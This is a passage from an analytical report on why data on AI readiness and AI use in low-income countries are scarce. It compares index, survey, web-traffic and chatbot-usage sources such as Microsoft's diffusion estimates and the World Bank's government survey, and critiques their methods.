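China's score actually rose by about 0.7 points in the revision, but other countries' scores rose more.

Even in the January report, the table is a better source than the text, some of which seems to date from December. The text still says that the Philippines rose seven places, which was true of its old rank of 49th, but a rank of 43rd would be a rise of 13 from the same starting point. The chapter on the Pacific ranks New Zealand 38th, but the table ranks it 37th.

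Oxford Insights also replaced the 2023 edition with a corrected one two weeks after releasing it, though it described those corrections as minor. The 2025 numbers to cite are those in the January ranking table.

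## Why data on low-income countries are scarce

Most of the gaps in Stanford's and Oxford Insights' data on low-income countries come from their sources. Both organisations rely largely on surveys, company databases and international organisations, which have the least data on the poorest countries. Data can be missing because a country has little AI activity or because nobody has recorded the activity that exists. Stanford excludes countries with too many gaps, while Oxford Insights has often filled gaps with estimates.

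### Telling little activity from unrecorded activity

When Diallo and colleagues checked the African data behind the 2022 Oxford Insights index, they could not always tell which had happened. They call a blank a true negative if researchers looked for national sources and found none, and a potential false negative if the source never covered the country. Many blanks and low figures are a mixture of the two, as simple arithmetic shows:

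recorded activity = actual activity × share of it that the source captures

Suppose Country A has 100 AI start-ups and an investment database lists 80 percent of them. Country B is poorer and has 10, of which the database lists 20 percent. The database then shows 80 start-ups in A and 2 in B, a ratio of forty to one, when the true ratio is ten to one.

The captured share is seldom known, but the way a source collects its data usually shows whether the share could be close to zero.

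| What is missing for a low-income country | Could the source have recorded it? | What the blank probably means |
|---|---|---|
| A machine on the Top500 supercomputer list | Yes, because a computer that powerful is hard to overlook | The country has none |
| Research papers on AI | Mostly, if the authors gave a local address | Few papers, though perhaps more than the database lists |
| A strategy in the OECD database | Only if somebody reported it | Unknown until someone checks the government's documents |
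| An open-data score | Only if the Global Data Barometer surveyed the country | Unknown for any country outside the 109 surveyed |
| LinkedIn figures on AI skills | Only if enough people there use the site | Unknown |

Comparing sources with different weaknesses also helps. A start-up database may miss a company that raised money locally, and a publication database may miss a paper in a small journal. If a country has almost no start-ups, papers or published code on record, a small AI industry is a more likely explanation than gaps in all three kinds of data.

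### Surveys are old, and few ask about AI

National surveys can show how many people and firms use AI, but many poorer countries run them rarely. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *Data for Development*, report that in the median low- or middle-income economy the latest labour force survey dates from 2019, the latest poverty survey from 2020 and the latest health survey from 2015. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so in at least half of these economies no labour force survey can have asked about it. In more than 30 of them, the latest labour, health, business, agriculture and poverty surveys are all more than five years old.

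Estimates are a poor substitute for measurements, even on subjects that statisticians have measured for decades. In Nigeria's 2018 survey, 34.2 percent of people were in poverty. A projection from that survey put the 2022 rate at 34.8 percent, but a new survey later put it at 41.8 percent. An estimate of AI use in a country that has never measured it would be based on even less data.

Outdated accounting methods can also undercount whole industries. When Ghana modernised its national accounts in 2010, its reported GDP rose by more than 60 percent, and three-quarters of the increase came from services that the old method had undercounted. Services include software and business support, where much AI work takes place.

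The World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators score countries from 0 to 100 on how well they collect, publish and use statistics. The web page *How good is your country at statistics?* shows that many countries scored above 90 in 2024 and only South Sudan scored below 30. The World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025) covers 188 economies. Between 2016 and 2024, the average score rose by 10 points in low-income countries and 12 in high-income ones, so the gap between them widened slightly, although the high-income average fell in 2024.

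Countries have improved much more at publishing data than at collecting them. The part of the score that measures services to users, such as online access, has grown by 25 percent since 2016, while the part that measures censuses, surveys and other sources has grown by 3 percent. An index that relies on published figures therefore has easier access to data, but the data still come from much the same surveys.

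The World Bank's main explanation is that richer countries can hire more statisticians and collect more data. Burkina Faso, a low-income country, nevertheless scores well above what its income would predict. The Bank credits its statistics office, which used its national strategy to improve data infrastructure, standards and public access. But even a good statistics office will only have data on AI if it decides to collect them.

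Few surveys that ask about AI reach low-income countries. The largest new source on firms is the World Bank's survey of AI adoption, which its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) uses. The survey covers 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, none of them a low-income country, plus a comparison group in the United States. About one in five small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots, modestly below the American share.

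The same report gives a "global" figure of 41 percent for teachers who had used AI in their teaching during the past year. Its table, based on OECD data, has columns for three income groups but none for low-income countries. Use was highest in lower-middle-income countries, the poorest group surveyed, at 51 percent, compared with 39 percent in high-income countries. The lower-middle-income countries that took part may not be typical, but the result is a reason not to assume that use always falls with income.

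ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) uses data from 3,335 people in 10 countries. India, a lower-middle-income country, is the poorest of them.

Research on particular uses of AI is just as scarce. The World Bank counts 9,762 studies of AI-based digital health tools. Only 57 of these tested AI for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and 17 of those measured its effect on health, quality of care or efficiency.

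### What platforms and registers leave out

Stanford and the OECD take many of their figures on jobs and skills from LinkedIn and from companies that collect online job advertisements. In low-income countries, only about a quarter of people use the internet, and many jobs are filled without an advertisement. The World Bank estimates that in many low- and middle-income countries 60 to 80 percent of workers are outside formal social insurance, a rough measure of informal work. LinkedIn data can miss informal workers who use AI, such as a tailor who writes to customers with a chatbot.

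Wider coverage is possible but hard for outsiders to check. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists Lightcast job advertisements from more than 100 countries, far more countries than Stanford's tool draws on. However, the licence does not let the World Bank team share the raw data, so readers cannot see how many advertisements a low-income country's figures are based on.

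Informal firms are missing from most business data because survey teams usually draw their samples from lists of registered firms. The World Bank's AI survey covers only formal firms with at least five employees. It interviewed 360 of them in Kenya, where a Microsoft-backed platform reaches over a million very small businesses a month with lessons on AI. A survey of formal firms cannot show whether those lessons have changed how these businesses work.

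Registration rules can exclude the businesses most likely to use AI. In Ethiopia, a new firm must prove it has leased an office before it can get a tax number, so an online business run from home cannot register. Investment databases also miss start-ups that live on their founders' savings, because there is no deal to record. The World Bank reports that in many African countries most start-up funding comes from foreign investors and goes disproportionately to domestic owners with foreign connections. These deals are the most likely to reach an international database.

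Language barriers reduce AI use and make existing AI activity harder to find. Most African languages have fewer than 10 hours of clearly licensed, usable audio for training speech systems, so a farmer who speaks only one of those languages cannot talk to the software. The World Bank tested four leading language models on questions about public services in 166 countries, and they scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for countries where English is the main official language, after allowing for income and other measures of government readiness. Researchers who use chatbots to search for AI policies will therefore tend to find more in Ghana than in Chad, even if the two governments have done equally much.

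The shortage of language data is cheaper to fix than most other data shortages. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and the country's research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. High-quality audio in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of less than $10 an hour.

The bias is stronger in some data sources than in others. Diallo and colleagues found that African countries were better represented in the count of AI research papers than in the university ranking that Oxford Insights used. The World Bank finds that AI activity on GitHub, where anyone with an internet connection can publish code for free, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income countries. Open records like these capture more of what poorer countries do than reputation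 surveys or professional network memberships, but they still favour people who write in English and use Western sites.

### Answering questionnaires takes staff

Much of the remaining data exists only if an official fills in a form. The OECD, Oxford Insights and Stanford all ask governments for information, each with its own definitions and deadline. The same few people in a small ministry may receive every request.

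There is indirect evidence that this keeps poor countries out of the data, such as Stanford's unanswered requests and the late African entries in the OECD database. The World Bank also reports that regulators in low-income countries cite inadequate budgets as a barrier to their work much more often than regulators in high-income countries do. A government that has to choose between running a data-protection office and describing it to a foreign institution can reasonably choose to run the office.

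Researchers can avoid questionnaires by using records that governments already publish. Nayyar and colleagues collected 6,127,564 public contracts from the World Bank, the Open Contracting Partnership and the EU's tender site, and used language models to identify those involving AI. They found 17,865 AI contracts that they could assign to an income group, or about 3 in every 1,000. This method requires no extra work from governments, but it covers only those that publish their contracts, and it misses AI use that involves no contract, such as ministry staff using free chatbots.

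### Collecting data inside countries

Several organisations have tried to fill the gaps by having people in or near each country collect the evidence. Of these, UNESCO collects the most detail on individual countries. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government find out how far it can apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A national team gathers figures, answers questions about law, society, the economy, science and education, and infrastructure, and consults officials, companies and civil society. The team can find a draft law or a university project that no international database lists. The resulting country report makes recommendations but gives no common score for ranking countries. Because AI changes quickly and countries do the assessment at different times, two reports may also describe different stages of the technology.

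The Global Index on Responsible AI combines local knowledge with scores. For its 2024 edition, a large network of researchers assessed 138 countries on 19 indicators covering human rights, governance and the capacity to use AI responsibly. Local researchers can read laws in the original language and know which ministry to ask. However, Puerta Pereira points out that the index measures stated commitments and policies rather than the AI systems governments actually run, and that its scores depend on the self-reported data available. A country whose government publishes little may therefore score too low, even if the researcher lives there.

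The Latin American AI Index covers 19 countries. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, and the UN's economic commission for the region produce it. Its 20 indicators cover the conditions for AI, research and adoption, and governance. Puerta Pereira praises its detailed country profiles and method but notes that the index is too new for long-term comparisons.

The index sorts countries into three equal groups by total score, so about six countries are always in the top group, even in a year when the whole region falls behind. A place in that group shows how a country compares with its neighbours and cannot be compared with a rank in Africa or Asia. The index covers no low-income countries, so it is useful to them mainly as a model. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which started in 2022, is a step in this direction. Diallo and colleagues describe its study of AI policies and use across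 Southern Africa.

### The World Bank's survey of governments

The World Bank's AI and Data for Better Governance Survey is the best recent attempt to collect comparable data directly from low-income countries. For its 2026 report, the Bank surveyed central digital agencies, ministries and the officials who run government information systems in 60 economies. The report's charts group 57 of these economies by income.

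| Income group | Economies in the survey's charts | Share of the World Bank's July 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 48% |
| Lower-middle | 12 | 26% |
| Upper-middle | 16 | 27% |
| High | 17 | 20% |

Stanford's tool shows the opposite pattern. The OECD's own digital government surveys also differ, as they cover 36 members and 8 membership candidates, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*.

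Low-income countries supplied some of the survey's examples of AI in government. Uganda has built an assistant that answers staff questions about human resources. The Democratic Republic of the Congo uses AI to help correct state examinations, and Burkina Faso has a tool that helps citizens navigate the law. The OECD's policy database did not include the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Burkina Faso in December 2024, and Stanford covers none of the three. Some of the tools may be newer than those lists, but an index that omits a country can miss this kind of activity.

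The World Bank reports, however, that 44 percent of governments' internal AI use consists of individual officials doing one-off tasks, such as summarising a document, and that the pattern is stronger in lower-income economies. None of the low-income economies had an organisation-wide licence for generative AI. Only 17 percent of low- and lower-middle-income economies had formal guidelines for staff, compared with 54 percent of richer ones, though another 48 percent of the poorer group were drafting them. In the low-income group, 58 percent of governments named the lack of policies and guidelines as a constraint.

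With 12 countries in the group, 58 percent is seven governments, and one different answer would move the figure by eight points. The governments that agreed to take part may be the more organised ones, in which case low-income countries are in a weaker position than the survey shows.

A digital agency may also underreport AI use, because it can't report use that it doesn't know about. The World Bank cites a UNESCO survey in which 44 percent of 560 judicial workers had used AI for work, but only 9 percent had received any guidance. The survey covered 96 countries, with an average of about six respondents in each, which is too few to describe the courts of any one country.

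Collecting new data this way is slow compared with how fast AI changes. Agencies described their licences in early 2026, and the results came out in August and September. Repeating the survey with the same questions and countries would make it much more valuable, because a single round cannot show whether the gap between rich and poor governments is closing.

### How much of the gap is real

Better data would still show much less AI activity in most low-income countries than in rich ones. The main evidence for this is the figures on basic infrastructure. All the figures in the table come from the *World Development Report 2026*.

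| | Low-income countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | less than half | nearly all, in middle- and high-income countries |
| People who use the internet, 2024 | about a quarter | 93%, in high-income countries |
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95%, in upper-middle- and high-income countries |
| Cost of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | about 60% | about 4%, in high-income countries |
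| Typical internet speed | under 25 Mbps | over 300 Mbps, in high-income countries |

Counting connections understates the gap because mobile data is expensive relative to income. Prinsloo and Stacy report that in low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package would take up nearly half of what a household has left after buying food. Fewer than one in five workers there have jobs highly exposed to AI, so many people would have little use for AI at work even with a good connection.

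By a rough calculation, differences in internet access alone could produce a fourfold gap in AI use between rich and poor countries, without any measurement error. About 37 percent of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, or about 40 percent of internet users if nine in ten people are online. If internet users in low-income countries, about a quarter of the population, used it at the same rate, about 10 percent of people there would use AI. The true figure is probably much lower because of costs and the shortage of tools in local languages, and ChatGPT use per internet user is 50 times higher in high-income countries.

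The counter-argument has limits, because some uses of AI do not need a user with an internet connection. In Ghana, the AI mathematics tutor Rori works by text message on basic phones, and the World Bank reports nearly a full year's extra learning for as little as $5 per pupil. A clinic or an advice line can also use AI on behalf of people who have never been online. The Bank measures generative AI use partly through website traffic, which would include none of these pupils or patients.

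Closer study doesn't always make a country look better. Angola ranked 163rd in the 2022 Oxford Insights index, and when Diallo and colleagues examined its policies, they found limited government capacity and money for technology, which fits the low rank. Burkina Faso's tools and unusually strong statistics office suggest that closer study there would find more than the indices record. Although neither country is likely to build a leading AI model soon, better data could change their positions relative to other poor countries, where scores are close together and a few recorded policies or tools can move a country many places.

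## Measuring AI use directly in low-income countries

Poor electricity supply and internet access suggest that few people in low-income countries use AI, but they don't show how few. Four organisations estimate AI use from records of computers, websites or chats, without waiting for national surveys, but their estimates differ widely. For mid-2025, Microsoft's researchers estimated that 5 to 11 percent of working-age people in most low-income countries used AI, while economists at the World Bank put the share below 1 percent.

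Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell AI, so they gain when it looks popular and when governments spend money on spreading it. However, their data are the main direct evidence of AI use in many countries.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind Microsoft's figures. The World Bank study *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) counts visits to AI websites. Anthropic and OpenAI count use of their own chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT. OpenAI explains its counting rules in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

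| Source | What it counts | Countries | Latest low-income figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues (Microsoft) | People aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, estimated from Windows computers | 147, of which 111 have their own estimate | 5–11%, first half of 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues (World Bank) | Visits to the 60 most popular generative AI tools | All four income groups | 0.7%, mid-2025 |
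| Anthropic | Use of Claude, relative to working-age population | More than 150 | None |
| OpenAI | Adults who sent ChatGPT a message in the past week | Those where ChatGPT operates | Growth only |

### From Windows computers to a share of the population

Windows sends Microsoft data on how people use their computers unless they opt out. Misra and colleagues use these data to see who visits any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They turn this into a share of the population in five steps:

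1. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in the month and work out what share of the rest used AI.
2. If unusually few people in a country share their data, they mix in the global average. A country with half the average opt-in rate gets half its own figure and half the world's.
3. They estimate how many people have a computer. They divide the number of active Windows machines by Windows' market share and by the working-age population, then rescale the result so that the country with the fewest computers gets 10 percent and a country at the 90th percentile gets 100.
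4. They multiply the results of the earlier steps to get the share of people who use AI on a computer. They then multiply that share by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to estimate AI users on phones. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, they use the regional average.
5. They add the two groups and subtract an estimate of the people in both.

The third step matters most for poor countries. Suppose a country has 2 computers for every 100 working-age people, while the country with the fewest has 1 and the country at the 90th percentile has 80. A fifth of its Windows users use AI, and its phones generate three times as much web traffic as its computers.

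| | Microsoft's method | Using the actual number of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows users who use AI | 20% | 20% |
| People with a computer | 11.1% | 2% |
| AI users on computers | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| AI users on phones | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Overlap | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| **AI users in the population** | **8.8%** | **1.6%** |

Most of the 8.8 percent comes from the 10 percent minimum. Misra and colleagues added it because countries with very few computers would otherwise get unrealistically low estimates, which is a fair point, since many people there go online only by phone. But they don't derive the 10 percent from any data. With a minimum of 5 percent, the same country would get 4.9 percent.

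The minimum hardly affects rich countries, where computers are common, so Microsoft's figures are much more reliable for Germany than for Rwanda. The phone estimate is also less reliable in poor countries, because it assumes that people who own only a phone use AI about as much as computer owners, who are probably richer and better educated.

### One figure for several countries

Microsoft gives a country its own estimate only if it has at least 2 million people and enough traffic. Misra and colleagues pool the other countries with their neighbours where possible and give each group one figure. Microsoft's table has a figure for Afghanistan and for all 21 low-income countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, but of these only Gambia and Rwanda have their own estimates.

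| AI users, first half of 2025 | Low-income countries with that figure |
|---|---|
| 10.64% | Gambia (own estimate) |
| 8.91% | Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique |
| 8.71% | Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Niger, Sierra Leone |
| 7.04% | Central African Republic, Chad, Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 6.37% | Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Uganda |
| 6.05% | Rwanda (own estimate) |
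| 5.15% | Afghanistan |

Ethiopia's population is far above the minimum, so it must have fallen short on traffic. Niger and Burkina Faso have the same figure as Nigeria, which has far more people than either, so the figure probably describes Nigerians more than anyone else. Misra and colleagues rightly criticise other AI indices for leaving out low-income countries, but their own table uses a regional average for 20 of these 22 countries. Oxford Insights did much the same with its peer groups.

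Dividing the regional figures by national data can give misleading results. In the table's column for AI users as a share of people with internet access, Burundi reaches 55 percent, well above France's 45, because the calculation divides an East African average by Burundi's own internet access, which is only about 12 percent. Chad's 51 percent has the same cause.

Such numbers can lead to contradictory claims, as they do for Malawi. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, countries such as Malawi, where people mostly speak languages with little online text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. But in the technical paper, Malawi has the same figure as Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, and 46 percent of its connected people use AI, one of the highest shares in the table. Unless Microsoft has better unpublished data on Malawi, it has no basis for a claim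 about the country.

Misra and colleagues also argue that lack of access, rather than lack of interest, holds back AI use in poor countries. Among the 111 countries with their own estimates, an average of 23 percent of connected people used AI in the 15 countries with the least internet access, compared with 20 percent in the rest. Limiting the comparison to the 111 avoids the Burundi problem but not the 10 percent minimum, which raises estimates most where computers are scarce, and internet access is often scarce in the same places.

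### Counting visits to AI websites

The World Bank's figures come from Semrush, a company that sells estimates of website traffic. The economists add up each country's estimated visits to AI tools and compare the total with its number of internet users. The first version, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang 2024), found that the 40 leading tools had nearly 3 billion visits in March 2024, 82.5 percent of them to ChatGPT. The 2025 version covers 60 tools.

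World Bank data show much lower AI use in poor countries than Microsoft's data do. According to the Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as low-income countries in May 2025, 8 times as many as lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many as upper-middle-income ones. Liu and colleagues put adoption in low-income countries at 0.7 percent, about a tenth of Microsoft's typical figure. If the 0.7 percent is a share of internet users, as in the Bank's other comparisons, it comes to less than 0.2 percent of the population, because only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online.

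One person can make many visits, but that can't explain the whole difference between the two sources. In Microsoft's data, 17 percent of connected people in Rwanda and 23 percent in Gambia used AI, compared with 28 percent in Germany, so Germany's rate was less than twice that of either country. For both sources to be right, the average user in a rich country would have to visit ChatGPT more than 25 times as often as the average user in a poor one.

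The two sources probably err in opposite directions. Microsoft's minimum pushes its estimates up. The World Bank's figure is probably too low because website traffic leaves out people who use ChatGPT through its phone app, and phones matter most where few people have computers. Traffic data can also be misleading for small countries. Misra and colleagues point out that the Bank's ranking put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, perhaps because of a few heavy users.

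Outsiders can't easily check the traffic figures because the World Bank's licence doesn't allow it to release Semrush's data. The OECD analysis *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses data from Semrush's rival Similarweb, so one way to test the figures would be to compare the two companies' estimates for the same poor countries. Anyone can download Microsoft's country estimates, but not the underlying Windows data.

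### Counting conversations with one chatbot

The Anthropic AI Usage Index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means use is in proportion to population, and a country with 2 percent of that population and 1 percent of the use scores 0.5. The method needs no estimates of device ownership, but it covers only Claude.

India shows why dividing by population matters. It accounts for 5.8 percent of all Claude use, more than any country except the United States, according to Anthropic's brief on India. Relative to its population, it scored only 0.27 in the September 2025 edition.

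The January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026), used data from November 2025, including about a million Claude conversations. Even a sample that large includes few conversations from small, poor countries. Rwanda has about 0.17 percent of the world's people, so if its score were 0.1, half of Nigeria's, about 170 of the million conversations would come from Rwanda. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* averaged the index by income group but left out low-income countries because there were too few observations. High-income countries averaged 2.02, and no other group averaged above 1.

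OpenAI can count its users directly. It treats an adult as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and it excludes countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate. Its published comparisons tend to drop more of the poorest countries after that count. The analysis of users' ages in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, which runs to June 2026, has complete estimates for 111 countries. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares how much reasoning people use in the 70 or so countries with the most users. People in the leading countries used three times as much as people in the lagging ones, but even the lagging countries in that group have far more users than Chad.

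OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, so it misses use under licences that universities and companies buy for their students or staff. This probably matters less in low-income countries, where the World Bank's survey found no government with such a licence.

### The same countries in two sources

Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures use different units, but dividing Microsoft's by the world average of 15.1 percent makes them roughly comparable. Both columns then show how far a country's value is above or below 1. Microsoft's data are for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's are from its September 2025 edition.

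| | AI users (Microsoft) | Multiple of world average (Microsoft) | Usage index (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Canada | 33.5% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| India | 14.2% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | 8.7% (regional figure) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Microsoft's and Anthropic's data both put Singapore first, Canada second and Nigeria last, but they differ on the order of India and Indonesia. They differ more on the size of the gaps between countries. Singapore's use is about 7 times Nigeria's in Microsoft's data and 23 times in Anthropic's. India looks close to average in one source and far below it in the other.

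They differ partly because they count different things. Microsoft counts people, so a student who asks one question a week counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day, while Anthropic counts use, which gives the programmer more weight. Anthropic's figures also reflect who chooses Claude, so a country where most people use ChatGPT or a free local chatbot would score low on its index even if it used as much AI as other countries. Even this rough comparison is impossible for low-income countries, because Anthropic's index has too few observations for them.

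### Whether poor countries are catching up

Microsoft's newest edition came out on 21 September 2026 and still covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives its main results, including that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Figures below for earlier periods are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

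| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the divide in AI use between the North and the South is widening. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. In early 2026, use rose by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South, which Microsoft reported as growth more than twice as fast in the North. Relative to their starting levels, use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South.

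The companies' findings seem to conflict mostly because they use different measures. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower human development. Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening* describes growth in low- and middle-income countries as more than four times faster than in richer ones. If adoption rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent in a poor country and from 10 to 25 percent in a rich one, it grows by 400 percent in the poor country and 150 percent in the rich one, but the gap between them widens from about 10 percentage points to more than 24.

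Liu and colleagues found that a country's income strongly predicted how much its adoption grew, which points towards a widening gap. By contrast, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* quotes Anthropic's January 2026 edition as finding "no evidence that low use countries are catching up", or that high-use countries were pulling away. Microsoft's steady ratio fits that result.

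None of these trends is specifically about low-income countries. The Global South presumably includes China and India, whose populations would dominate its average, so a lack of growth in the 25 low-income countries would barely affect it. Better national estimates exist for some richer African countries. According to iAfrica, Microsoft's figures for AI use in early 2026 were 23.1 percent for South Africa, about 15 percent for Namibia and Botswana, and 10.1 percent for Nigeria.

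### High use in middle-income countries

In a presentation of their 2024 study, Liu and Wang reported that middle-income countries produced half of the traffic to the leading generative AI tools, and that use in India, the Philippines, Brazil and Mexico was higher than GDP would predict. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. The two shares don't show a trend, because the first covers 40 tools and the second only ChatGPT.

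Middle-income countries account for half of the traffic but about three-quarters of the world's people. AI use is therefore not confined to rich countries, but the finding doesn't show that people in middle-income countries use AI as much as people in rich ones.

Worldwide, AI use tends to be higher in richer countries. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the share of people who use AI, where 1 would mean that both measures rank countries in the same order. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person had a 0.7 percent higher usage index. On that estimate, a country with a tenth of another's GDP per person would have about a fifth of its AI use.

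That pattern may not hold among middle-income countries. Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and argued that income does not explain differences in Claude use within this group. Microsoft's table suggests something similar for AI in general. Jordan, Indonesia and Iran all have a GDP per person of roughly $4,500 to $4,900, but the share of AI users is 25 percent in Jordan, 12 percent in Indonesia and 10 percent in Iran, where Microsoft warns that its data are thin. India has more than twice Bangladesh's share of users at about the same income.

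The finding that "developing countries" produce nearly half of ChatGPT's traffic is about middle-income countries such as Brazil and India, and shouldn't be extended to poorer ones. The share would be almost the same if nobody in a low-income country used ChatGPT.

### What all of these counts miss

OpenAI publishes no usage data for countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate. People there can often still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, so their use is counted there. This can inflate the figures of a small country that hosts many VPN connections, while the users' own country appears to have no users.

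Shared devices have the opposite effect to Microsoft's minimum. A family sharing one phone, or students taking turns at a college computer, usually appear in the data as one user. Microsoft's 90-minute rule may also drop people who use a computer only occasionally, and they are probably more common in poor countries.

AI use inside other apps is even harder to count. Microsoft's list includes Meta's AI website, but people who use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp never visit that site. Pupils' use of a text-message tutor in Ghana does not appear in any of the four sources. If AI spreads in low-income countries mainly through messaging, these counts could miss much of it.

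Liu and colleagues found that several Chinese AI tools have more than 90 percent of their users in China, so leaving those out has little effect on usage figures for Africa. DeepSeek is the important exception. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes its growth in Africa, helped by partnerships with the Chinese technology company Huawei. Microsoft and the World Bank both count visits to DeepSeek's own site, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's data don't cover its users, who may include many of the people missing from those companies' African figures. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run them, so a local company can build a service on them without sending anyone to DeepSeek's site. Traffic counts wouldn't identify that company's customers as AI users unless they also tracked the new service.

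Most of these gaps make AI use in poor countries look lower than it is. The 10 percent minimum in Microsoft's method makes it look higher, and the published data don't show which effect is larger.

### A survey that found 97.5 percent

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can ask people what they use on any device, but they have problems of their own. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a survey in which 97.5 percent of online adults in Kenya had used at least one AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. Another major report, presumably Microsoft's, put Kenya at 8.7 percent. Microsoft had estimated 7.8 percent for the first half of 2025.

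The survey covers adults who are online, while Microsoft's figure covers everyone of working age. Microsoft's data imply that about 36 percent of Kenyans use the internet. If 97.5 percent of them use AI, that is about 35 percent of the population. Adjusting for the different denominators therefore reduces the gap between the two figures from elevenfold to fourfold.

The rest of the gap must come from who answered and what counted as use. A survey of online adults tends to reach keen internet users, and someone who saw an AI summary above their search results may have reported using AI. Microsoft's count would leave out that person, along with most people who use AI only inside other apps. A sensible range for Kenya is 9 to 35 percent, and neither headline number should be cited alone.

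Adding a few AI questions to a household survey would give a better estimate of AI use in low-income countries than any refinement of the traffic data, because the survey could include people who are offline, share a phone or use AI through text messages. The questions should cover named services and recent use, and the results should be reported as a share of all adults.

### Whether readiness predicts use

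Misra and colleagues note that the five countries with the highest AI use, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France, all appear in the top 20 of several AI indices. This is weak evidence that readiness causes use, since both increase with wealth. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) found that scores on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index rise with a country's life expectancy, higher education and economic size in 1960.

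A more useful question is whether countries with high readiness scores use AI more than others with similar incomes. Mandon's study identified countries that are better prepared for AI than the structure of their economies would predict, but did not compare preparedness with use. Microsoft's table allows a rough comparison for three of the seven low- and lower-middle-income countries on Mandon's list. Each can be compared with countries that have a similar GDP per person and their own estimates of AI use.

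| Better prepared than expected | AI users, first half of 2025 | Countries with similar GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 6.1% | Lesotho 8.8%, Gambia 10.6% |
| Morocco | 10.6% | Bolivia 10.9%, Honduras 12.4%, Egypt 12.5%, Philippines 17.1% |
| India | 14.2% | Cambodia 4.6%, Bangladesh 6.5%, Nicaragua 10.0%, Côte d'Ivoire 10.8% |

India uses more AI than its peers, but Rwanda and Morocco use less. Ghana is also on Mandon's list, but the table gives only a regional figure for West Africa, so Ghana can't be compared with its peers.

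The Oxford Insights index also ranks the only two low-income African countries with their own estimates of AI use in the opposite order to those estimates. Rwanda is the highest-ranked low-income country in the 2025 index, with 48.5 points. Gambia has fewer than 30, yet Microsoft estimates that its people use AI at nearly twice Rwanda's rate. Two countries are too few to show whether readiness scores track use, and a government can be well prepared to use AI in public services while few of its citizens use chatbots. Rwanda's policies may also take years to affect use.

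Across all low-income countries, readiness scores could correlate well with AI use even if readiness had no effect on it. This is because Microsoft's shared usage figures make neighbouring countries look alike, and any peer averages in the Oxford Insights index would do the same. A fair test would include only countries with their own usage estimates and mostly measured readiness scores, and would compare countries with similar incomes. With today's data, that would exclude almost every low-income country.

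## What partial coverage does to global claims and policy comparisons

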